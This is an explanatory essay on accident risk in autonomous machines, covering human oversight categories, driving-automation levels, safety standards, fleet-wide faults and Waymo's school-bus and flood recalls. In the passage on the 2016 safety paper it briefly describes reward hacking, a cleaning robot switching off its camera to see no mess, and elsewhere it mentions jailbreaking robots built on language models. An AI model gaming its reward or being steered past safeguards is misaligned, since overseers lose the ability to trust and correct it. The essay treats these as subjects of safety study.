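# AI safety problems in machines that act on their own: road vehicles, warehouse, farm and military robots

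## What autonomous control is and what counts as an accident

Autonomous machines are vehicles, robots and weapons that sense their surroundings, choose a movement and carry it out without waiting for a person to approve it. Most older automatic machines repeat a fixed motion, often behind a fence, while many autonomous machines work in the same space as people.

These machines work in four settings. On the roads, the largest American example is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. In February 2026 it had 3,000 cars giving more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In warehouses, Amazon uses a mobile robot called Proteus. *Amazon's New Proteus Warehouse Robot Is Fully Autonomous* (Dent, 2026) reported that employees can now direct it in ordinary language. On farms, tractors such as John Deere's driverless 8R till fields while the farmer follows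 the work on a phone. In war, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. It is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area for a target and then flies into it. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target with its radio link cut, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

### One turn of the control cycle

All four kinds of machine repeat the same basic cycle of sensing, interpreting, planning and moving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into the path of a driverless taxi.

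Waymo says its Jaguar cars use 29 cameras to detect traffic lights, signs and people, lidar to measure distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar, which keeps working in rain and fog, to measure speed. Software combines these readings into a list of objects, such as a van, a pedestrian and the road surface, and predicts several paths that each moving object might take. A planner then computes the car's own path and speed. In Waymo's design, a separate onboard check compares that path with physical limits and traffic law. The brakes and steering then act, and the cycle repeats as the sensors read the changed scene.

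Interpretation happens at two speeds. A fast component tracks objects from moment to moment, because "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car, as Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov put it in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A slower component, a vision-language model (a neural network that handles images and text together), interprets unusual scenes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so an object tracker alone would detect no obstacle to driving past, and the slower model signals the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such models as too slow for real-time control and weak at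 judging space, so the slower model could not drive the car by itself.

In an ordinary car, a person does the interpreting and planning. In a car with driver assistance, the software does some of that work, but the person can still intervene by braking or steering when the car begins to do something wrong. A driverless taxi has no one in that position and relies on remote assistance staff, who answer questions from the car's software. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty at any one time for the whole Waymo fleet, or one for every forty-odd cars. They do not watch the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice.

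The median one-way message delay was about 150 milliseconds for staff in America and 250 for staff abroad. At 30 mph, a car covers about four metres in the time a question and its answer take to travel to and from an American centre, not counting the time someone takes to read the question. Remote assistance can therefore help a stopped taxi get past confusing roadworks, but it is too slow to stop a moving one from hitting a pedestrian.

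Companies differ in how much control their remote staff have over the vehicle. Waymo told Congress that its remote staff had never driven its taxis during operations on American roads, though a few could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its remote staff can take control and drive at up to 10 mph (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

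### Who can correct a decision, and in time for what

For safety purposes, the useful measure of autonomy is the share of a machine's decisions that it carries out without a person approving them or being able to correct them in time. Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability, so a very capable system that needs a person's approval before it acts is less autonomous than a crude one that doesn't.

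Military writers have the best-known vocabulary for the person's position. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the categories in the US directive on autonomy in weapons:

- A person "in the loop" selects the target or the specific group of targets, and the weapon engages only those.
- A person "on the loop" monitors a weapon that selects its own targets, and can halt an engagement.
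- With the person "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets after activation with no further intervention.

A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator chose its target, yet the operator may have no way to call it back after launch. The power to approve a machine's action is therefore separate from the power to correct it, and a person may have only one of them. A commentary in the defence journal War on the Rocks suggests abandoning the "loop" language, on the ground that it falsely implies continuous human oversight. That seems right at least for the middle category, where a person's veto is useful only if there is enough time to use it.

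A machine's autonomy also depends on what its operators allow it to do. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, and the company markets it as supervised by an operator who may step in. According to Just Security, however, Anduril's chief executive described a stricter practice in a 2023 interview, in which the operator makes the final decision on each engagement. A change of orders alone could therefore make the same drone more autonomous. Autonomy also does not require modern AI. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters without an operator in the early 1990s.

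Remote assistance fits none of the three positions. The person neither approves every action nor watches for errors, and helps only when the software requests it. A wrong decision that the software does not flag as uncertain never reaches a human. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned declined to say how often their cars request help, so outsiders cannot estimate how autonomous any of these fleets is.

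### The six driving levels

Road engineers use a different scheme, the J3016 standard from the engineering association SAE International. Its latest revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving features by how they divide the work between software and a person.

| Level | What the software does while engaged | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
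| 0 | Nothing sustained; warnings and emergency braking do not count | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Drives, within set conditions | May stop watching, but must respond to a request to take over |
| 4 | Drives, within set conditions, and can bring the car to a safe stop unaided | Rides as a passenger |
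| 5 | As Level 4, wherever a typically skilled driver could manage | Rides as a passenger |

The "set conditions" are the places, weather, speeds and situations for which the maker designed the feature. Engineers call them the operational design domain. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a particular military base, by day, and at no more than 25 mph. When a Level 4 vehicle is about to leave these conditions, or when something in it breaks, it must come to a stable stop, such as by parking on the shoulder. SAE calls this a minimal risk condition.

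An automation level conveys little unless the operating conditions are also stated. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

The levels also reflect the manufacturer's intentions. The manufacturer assigns them based on the design, and SAE holds that no set of tests could establish a feature's level from outside. If the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car is still Level 3 and that person still has the role of standby driver. But if autonomy is measured by who can correct a mistake in time, the car has become much more autonomous. SAE avoids the word "autonomous", partly because people apply it to everything from Level 1 upward, and partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help, as Waymo's vehicles do on remote staff.

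### Training, policy and reward

The software that links sensing to movement is increasingly a learned policy. A policy is a rule that takes a description of the situation and returns an action. Engineers could write one by hand ("if an object is closer than ten metres, brake"), but nobody can write enough such rules for a city street. Instead, they train a neural network, which is in effect a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. The training procedure alters these values to improve the network's outputs.

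Training a policy requires a measure of how well it performs. In supervised learning, the measure is a set of examples labeled with the right answers, such as recordings of good human driving. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a reward, a number that goes up for results the designers want and down for results they don't want. Waymo does reinforcement learning in simulation, where collisions do no harm. The simulated traffic has to react to the car's moves, because a replay of recorded traffic would continue unchanged even if the car swerved or braked.

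Training on road data then continues between software releases. An automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and the company generates better alternatives as new training data. The company sends the revised policy to the cars after simulation tests and a safety review.

Robots that take spoken or written orders often rely on a newer design, the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Embodied AI*, a survey of risks from AI in physical machines, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) expected such models to bring sharp jumps in what robots can do. These models can also fail in a new way, by misidentifying an object in view and then producing a plausible plan based on the mistake.

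Designers can inspect a learned policy's training data, reward and resulting behaviour, but no line of code contains the decision to brake.

### Accidents, misuse and attacks

For these machines, an accident is unintended harm from a system that someone is using for its intended task. A taxi that hits a cyclist on the way to a pick-up has had an accident. If someone has broken into its software and steered it, that is an attack, and someone who deliberately sends a delivery robot to block a fire exit is misusing it. Perlo and colleagues make the same distinction. They classify jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a language model's safeguards, as malicious. Researchers have shown that it also works on robots that contain such models. One of their accidental cases is a swarm of robots that gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself.

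Calling an event an accident does not excuse anybody. Most accidents have a cause that a designer, operator or manager could have dealt with, and a human mistake that contributes to an accident does not make it misuse. In a recent case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after remote staff gave the car incorrect information. In the account from Senator Markey's office, nobody was hurt, so this was a near miss at most, but it would have been an accident in the full sense if the car had hit a child crossing the road. The case also counts against the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice.

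An accident is harder to define for weapons, because they are meant to cause harm. A drone that destroys the tank its operator chose has worked as intended, but one that destroys a bus it misclassified as a tank has had an accident. If the enemy used a decoy to cause that error, the case is both an attack and a design failure, and it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly.

### The 2016 list

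Much of how researchers now classify these accidents comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted to move discussion away from speculation about superintelligence and towards faults that people could study in existing systems. They defined accidents more narrowly than the definition above, as harm from a badly specified goal, a careless learning process or some other machine learning error, so a snapped brake cable would not count. They illustrated this with five ways an imaginary office cleaning robot could go wrong.

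- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route, and its goal did not mention vases.
- Reward hacking: with a reward for seeing no mess, it switches off its own camera.
- Scalable oversight: people can check its judgement only occasionally, so it must learn from little feedback that a stray sweet wrapper is rubbish and a stray phone is not.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
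- Distribution shift: habits that it learned in an office prove dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong goal. Scalable oversight concerns a correct goal that is impractical to check often. The last two problems can arise even when the goal is correct.

In the same paper, Amodei and colleagues named three trends that would make accidents a more serious problem: the spread of reinforcement learning, more complex surroundings, and growing autonomy. They reasoned that a system that only makes recommendations can typically do limited harm, because a person decides whether to act on them. A system with direct control, such as one that runs an industrial process, "can cause harms in a way that humans cannot necessarily correct or oversee".

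The paper covers this in a few sentences, without data, as a forecast of where research would be needed. When it appeared, no company was carrying the public in driverless cars. By August 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 200 million miles. So although the question originated in this paper, the paper is a poor guide to what engineers can now do about it.

The reasoning holds up fairly well, with two reservations. First, recommendations are safe only if the recipient really checks them. In the school-bus case, the usual roles were reversed, and a machine accepted a human's bad advice even though it had the power to refuse. Second, "direct control" combines two properties that can vary separately, autonomy and physical reach. Physical reach is how much harm a machine's motion can do, given its mass, speed, tools and surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner has plenty of autonomy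 but can do very little harm, whereas a tower crane with a human at the controls has almost no autonomy but can kill several people with one dropped load.

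## How autonomy and physical reach raise the cost of an error

The robot vacuum cleaner and the tower crane differ in separate factors of one product:

*expected harm per hour = decisions per hour × error rate × share of errors nobody corrects × chance that someone or something is exposed × severity*

Autonomy raises the share of errors that nobody corrects. Physical reach raises severity and often exposure. Because these factors multiply, their product can stay small if one of them is very small, as severity is for a robot vacuum cleaner.

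Exposure and severity should be measured in the cases where an error goes uncorrected. People are likely to miss the errors that unfold fastest, and these tend to do the most damage, so multiplying overall averages would underestimate the expected harm.

### One system as adviser and as controller

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and gets one in 10,000 wrong, or one every ten hours. If it only recommends moves to a person, who catches 95% of the errors before acting, one error is carried out every 200 hours. If the same system controls the brakes and steering directly and nobody can step in, every error is carried out, or one every ten hours. The expected harm is twenty times as high, even though the software is no worse. To bring the harm back to the level it had as an adviser, engineers would have to cut the error rate to one in 200,000.

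The factor of twenty depends on the share of errors the person caught. Removing someone who caught 99% of them would multiply the harm by a hundred, while removing someone who caught half would only double it. The 95% figure is also generous, since 1,000 decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds, and few people could check decisions properly at that pace for long. A real advisory system would probably make far fewer recommendations, so handing it control would also raise the number of decisions per hour.

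### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car engineers already use most of these factors. ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it list hazardous events, such as a loss of braking in traffic, and rate each one on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, which runs up to E4, measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability, an average driver's ability to avoid the harm, runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

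The engineers then add the three numbers, as described in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). Totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 correspond to safety levels A, B, C and D, and D has the strictest requirements. Adding class numbers is roughly equivalent to multiplying probabilities, provided that each step up a scale represents a similar multiple. The error rate has no scale because the rating determines how hard the maker must work to keep the fault rare.

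A braking fault that could kill someone (S3) in an everyday situation (E4) totals 8, which is level B, if almost any driver could cope with it (C1). Without a driver, the controllability rating rises to C3, the total to 10 and the level to D. According to the 2018 paper, the rating generally rises to C3 for every hazard from automation Level 3 upwards, because the person on board may be blind, disabled or untrained. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) adds that the stricter level spreads to older components. If a driverless system relies on brakes from a model designed for human drivers, engineers have to reanalyse those brakes.

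Once every hazard is rated C3, the scale no longer distinguishes a car that can bring itself to a safe stop from one that cannot. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to address this. "Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a backup system and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. "Predictability" is how well pedestrians and other drivers can tell what the vehicle will do next, which matters because they too can get out of the way.

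Transferability has four classes, from T0 (a seamless backup) to T3 (no working backup). Shinde and colleagues want makers to report the gap between the class they designed for and the class that tests support in a given place. For example, engineers might design a truck to pull onto the hard shoulder after a sensor failure and rate its transferability T1. Where the shoulder is blocked, the truck can only stop in its lane, which might rate T2. The gap is one class, and the maker must then qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck off that road. The scheme is still a proposal to standards bodies, and the thresholds between classes have not been settled.

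ISO 26262 also counts fewer kinds of harm than the formula does. Koopman and Widen point out that it covers only injury to people and does not require engineers to add up the risks of separate hazards. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property, animals and the environment, and strongly recommends adding up the risks. The total is the better guide for a machine with no driver, because many small hazards can together pose more risk than one that the engineers have dealt with.

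### Mass, speed and the human body

One measure of physical reach is kinetic energy, half the mass times the square of the speed. A 2,300 kg car at 65 mph carries about 970,000 joules, about 2,200 times the 450 joules of a 400 kg warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace. The car's greater mass accounts for a factor of less than six, and its greater speed accounts for the remaining factor of about 375. The car would gain as much energy as it has at 65 mph by falling 43 metres, and the robot would gain its 450 joules by falling 11 centimetres.

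A machine's kinetic energy indicates the worst that its motion could do, but it is a poor guide to how badly one pedestrian will be hurt. For that pedestrian, the vehicle's speed matters much more than its weight. Even a small car vastly outweighs a person, so extra weight makes little difference, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024).

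In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, so they weighted the crashes to match national figures. They estimated that the pedestrian's risk of death is 1% at an impact speed of 20 mph, 10% at 31 mph, 50% at 42 mph and 90% at 53 mph. Each additional kilometre per hour raises the odds of death by about 13%.

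Other curves for the risk of death differ, though all rise steeply. A German curve reaches 10% at about 35 mph, and an older American one at 24 mph. *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a study of Toronto's streets, quotes a figure that fewer than one person in five survives an impact at 50 km/h (31 mph), while Monfort and Mueller put survival at that speed at 90%. Samples with too many severe crashes would overstate the risk of death if they were not weighted to correct for this, so the lower estimate is probably closer to the truth. Vehicle shape explains some of the difference between countries. Between 15 and 35 mph, the risk of serious injury rises from 9% to 52% for a car of median height, and from 11% to 91% for a median pickup.

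To use these risks in the worked example, we assume that one in 100 uncorrected errors ends with the vehicle hitting a pedestrian. The death risks below come from data, but the other inputs are invented.

| | Impact at 20 mph | Impact at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser; a person catches 95% of errors | One death per 2,000,000 hours | One death per 105,000 hours |
| Controller; nobody catches any | One death per 100,000 hours | One death per 5,300 hours |

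Removing the person multiplies the deaths by 20 and the higher speed multiplies them by 19, so the two changes together multiply them by 380.

Speed also cuts the time available for a correction. Under hard braking, a car at 65 mph needs roughly 60 metres and four seconds to stop, while the warehouse robot can stop in about a metre. Better software does not remove this limit, because a vehicle cannot brake faster than "speed, mass, road conditions, and traction allow", according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026).

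Machines can injure people in ways that impact curves do not cover. At walking pace, crushing is the greater danger, and a robot that pins a worker against a rack can keep pushing for as long as its motor runs. Tools and payloads can also cause injury. A light drone has little kinetic energy, but the explosive it carries may kill everyone nearby.

### Harm that nobody can undo

If a program deletes a customer's records, staff can often restore them from a backup, but a broken spine can't be restored that way. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of AI in physical machines, think the most dangerous property of such systems is that they act directly on the world, so the consequences are often irreversible. In the formula, a correction counts only if it comes before the harm becomes permanent, which may leave only a second when a car is heading towards a pedestrian.

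Some harm occurs well after the action that caused it. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The handover may be slow and gentle, so a force sensor would register nothing unusual, and a speed limit or soft bumper would not prevent the injury. Perlo and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that places a full glass of milk on a tilted table. People have more time to intervene in such cases, but nothing alerts them that they should. According to Alt and colleagues, existing safety standards deal only with immediate harm on impact.

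A machine can also make an accident worse after the first impact. In San Francisco in October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software failed to detect that she was underneath, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (Bauranov, 2026, *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*). Koopman and Widen acknowledge that a more defensive driver might have avoided the first impact. They mainly criticize the car for moving again before its software had established where the injured person was. Eight months later a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over with the barrier hooked onto it, and scraped five parked vehicles.

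### The same fault in every vehicle

The formula gives an average, and two fleets with the same average can have very different worst days. If 4,000 cars each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day, the fleet averages four such failures a day.

If the failures are independent, the daily count stays close to four, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of two. The worst day in ten years would probably see about 13 failures. If all the failures instead come from one software fault that affects every car at once, nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 4,000 cars fail. A decade would bring three or four such days. The average is still four failures a day, but the standard deviation is 126. A city that could cope with 13 stranded or crashed cars might be unable to cope with 4,000.

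The same is true of fleets of AI agents in general, according to a theorem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). In a large fleet of independent agents, good and bad luck average out, but the effect of a bad update to a model they all share does not, however many agents there are. The paper's applications are in software and finance, but the reasoning applies to any fleet that runs a common model.

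Real fleets fall between the two extremes, because a shared fault does harm only where something triggers it. In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. Every car in the fleet had the fault, but very few would ever meet a pickup towed like that. Similarly, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that in November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

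A single event can disrupt many vehicles at once. In 2024 Koopman and Widen described cases in which many robotaxis had stalled together, including one after a concert overloaded the mobile network, and asked what a power cut to the traffic signals would do. On 20 December 2025, a blackout hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests led to a backlog and delays.

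*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, reports that the 829 Waymo cars in the area stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions during the blackout. One of them held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency concedes that it is hard to separate the effect of the stalled cars from that of the blackout itself. Hundreds of cars followed the same cautious rule at the same time, so the disruption did not require any of them to break down. Some stalled taxis also blocked others, as a commentary from Stanford CIS observed.

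An attacker who gained control of a fleet's software could cause the same kind of simultaneous failure on purpose.

Shared software also has an advantage, because a fleet operator can correct every car after one crash, while a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving. Waymo began sending out its fix nine days after the collisions with the towed pickup and finished about three weeks after that. A gradual release limits the damage if the update is faulty, but it leaves some cars with the old fault for longer.

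### Objections

Autonomy can lower exposure by taking people out of danger. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, applied ISO 26262 to a truck that shields roadworks on a motorway's hard shoulder. An inattentive motorist is more likely to hit this truck than any other vehicle at the site, so removing its driver protects that person. Machines may also react faster than people and are not distracted by phones, and Waymo's own research found that its vehicles had fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

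Both points are right and fit the formula. In the worked example, a controller that made errors less than a twentieth as often as the adviser would do less harm overall, even with nobody to catch its mistakes. Autonomy raises the expected harm from each error, but the total harm can still fall if errors are rare enough.

Physical machines also seem easier to contain than software in some ways. A forklift can hit only what is in its building, while a program with network access can act on thousands of computers within minutes. Exponent recommends limits on speed, force and torque that apply whatever the AI computes, and such limits have no obvious equivalent for a program that writes emails. Alt and colleagues, by contrast, argue that robots are harder to shut down or restore to an earlier version, because someone may have to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes to do it. The difficulty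 depends partly on the number of robots, since a fleet scattered across a country is harder to contain than one robot behind a fence, particularly if the fault has also cut the fleet's connection.

People have long disputed whether complexity itself causes accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot follow and are so tightly coupled that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) explain that, under this theory, reorganising does not solve the problem, because centralising control tightens the coupling and decentralising it adds complexity.

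High-reliability researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. These organisations train constantly, build in redundancy and let people on the spot make decisions within a strong common culture. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two schools by looking at how organisations change over time. In this account, a well-run organisation stays safe for years while its daily practice drifts away from its written procedures, until an unusual event requires close coordination that its staff can no longer manage.

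Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A machine that runs on software can do exactly what its designers specified, every time, and still hurt someone if the specification is wrong for the situation. Cruise's software, for example, successfully carried out a pull-over manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian trapped under the car.

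Perrow's theory is too general to settle whether a given fleet is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who applies it to a particular AI system should first describe the actual interactions. Those in the San Francisco blackout can be described: cars requested confirmation at dark traffic signals, the requests formed a queue, cars waited in the road for answers, and the waiting cars blocked other cars and an ambulance. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when its fleet was small, but the rule became a source of coupling as the fleet grew. Waymo said after the blackout that it was adapting the rule to its current scale.

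Complexity raises harm by making errors more frequent, harder to correct or more likely to coincide, so it is not a separate term in the formula. Good organisation can reduce all three effects, but severity is harder to reduce. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that autonomous weapons make normal accidents more dangerous even if they introduce no new kinds of failure, because a machine built to kill can do far more harm when it goes wrong.

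## Conditions the system was not trained for

The error rate in the formula is an average over the situations in which somebody measured it. Suppose a car's software misreads one in 10,000 ordinary street scenes and one in five unusual ones, and that one scene in 100,000 is unusual. The overall error rate is 1.02 in 10,000, so the unusual scenes hardly affect the test score. If the company moves the car to a city where one scene in 100 is unusual, the rate rises to about 21 in 10,000, about twenty times as high, with no change to the software.

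Distribution shift is the engineering term for a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it meets in use. Amodei and colleagues were particularly concerned about silent errors, where nothing in the output shows that the decision is unreliable.

### From an unfamiliar scene to a wrong movement

Training does little to constrain a network's outputs for inputs very different from the training examples. The network still returns an answer for any image, because it is a formula.

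A network might sort the view ahead into "clear road", "standing water" and "vehicle". It computes a raw score for each label, then turns the scores into shares that add up to one by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With raw scores of 6, 1 and 0, the share for "clear road" is 403 out of 407, or 99%. The share only compares the three labels with one another, so it is high whenever one score is much higher than the others, even if the image fits none of the labels. A washed-out road under a smooth sheet of brown water might get a high share for "clear road" because nearly every flat, dull surface in the training images was a road.

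The planner then receives "clear road, 99%" and keeps its speed. If it receives only the label and the percentage, it cannot distinguish this 99% from a 99% based on thousands of similar training images. A second sensor may prevent the error, but only if it responds differently to the same scene.

Conditions can differ from those in training in how things look, how they are combined, or which rule applies to them. Dust on a lens changes how a familiar object looks, and training on more varied images is a fairly good remedy. Two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit a pickup that was facing backwards at an angle behind a tow truck, which was a new combination of common vehicles. The woman killed by an Uber test car in 2018 could also be described as a new combination, since she was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. When the rule changes, the scene looks familiar but calls for a different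 response. A driver may usually pass a bus that has stopped at the kerb, but not a school bus with its red lights flashing, so the system has to do more than recognise the bus.

### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). By mid-January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 24 violations. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine, though the later Claims Journal article gives six.

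The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2025. It was responding to media reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus while children were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. The cars already had features to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

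By Waymo's account, the software misread the situation rather than failing to recognise a bus, and the planner acted on that misreading as designed. A change elsewhere in the same software meant that the feature that kept cars out of the way of buses began to receive predictions unlike those it had worked with before, even if nothing on the street had changed. The update also exposed a fault in the priorities, since getting out of a bus's way could outrank staying stopped for it. This fault had done no known harm while the older predictions rarely triggered it.

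Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past its extended stop arm. The company began correcting the software across its fleet on 5 November and finished on 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

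On 20 November the school district's lawyer complained of five more violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November announcing the update. Those five alone are weak evidence against the correction, because some cars did not receive it until the 17th. Later violations are stronger evidence. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different makers and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. "After that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transport director told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. He also said that some of the cars had not stopped at all before approaching a bus, which does not fit well with a fault in cars that were already "stopped or stopping".

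One failure after the recall had a different cause, which was wrong information from remote staff. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the 12 January incident. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a four-lane street in Austin. Its software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The software had flagged its uncertainty and waited for help, as engineers would want, but the agent's answer was wrong. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

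On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query, which examines whether the correction was adequate and covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA kept the total confidential and that Waymo said it had received no citations since March. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating the Austin incidents separately.

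Most of the incidents happened after the recall, so it did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year has passed since the correction, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped a good deal. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it had seen "material improvement". Testing that claim would require a count of incidents per bus encountered, which nobody has published. The same count is needed for a fair comparison with human drivers, who illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year.

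### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. That month, floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

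In this case too, the sensors detected something and the vehicle responded to it wrongly. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle or a doubtful shadow, but it is inadequate for deep water, where even a slow car can float.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate. It changed their maps and used weather controls to keep them away from fast roads when the flood risk was high. This remedy was interim, and in May the company was still developing a final one. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the rush hour, and another empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road. One passenger's 20-minute trip took two and a half hours because her taxi got stuck three times. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the flooding had begun before the weather service issued an advisory (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis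 got stuck in flash floods*, 2026).

Waymo halted service in five cities, as Transport Topics reported in *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, and later in a sixth. Weather restrictions depend on forecasts and do not cover floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to one.

### Dust, crop height and season

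Farm machines encounter fewer road users than road vehicles do, but their background changes more. A detector trained to find people against bare soil in spring must also find them in August among maize taller than they are. Dust behind the implement reduces image contrast, and low sun lengthens shadows. Someone crouching between rows may be hidden except for a hat and part of a shoulder. Four crop heights, three levels of dust, four kinds of light and three degrees of concealment make 144 combinations for a single crop. Images collected over a few weeks will miss many of them.

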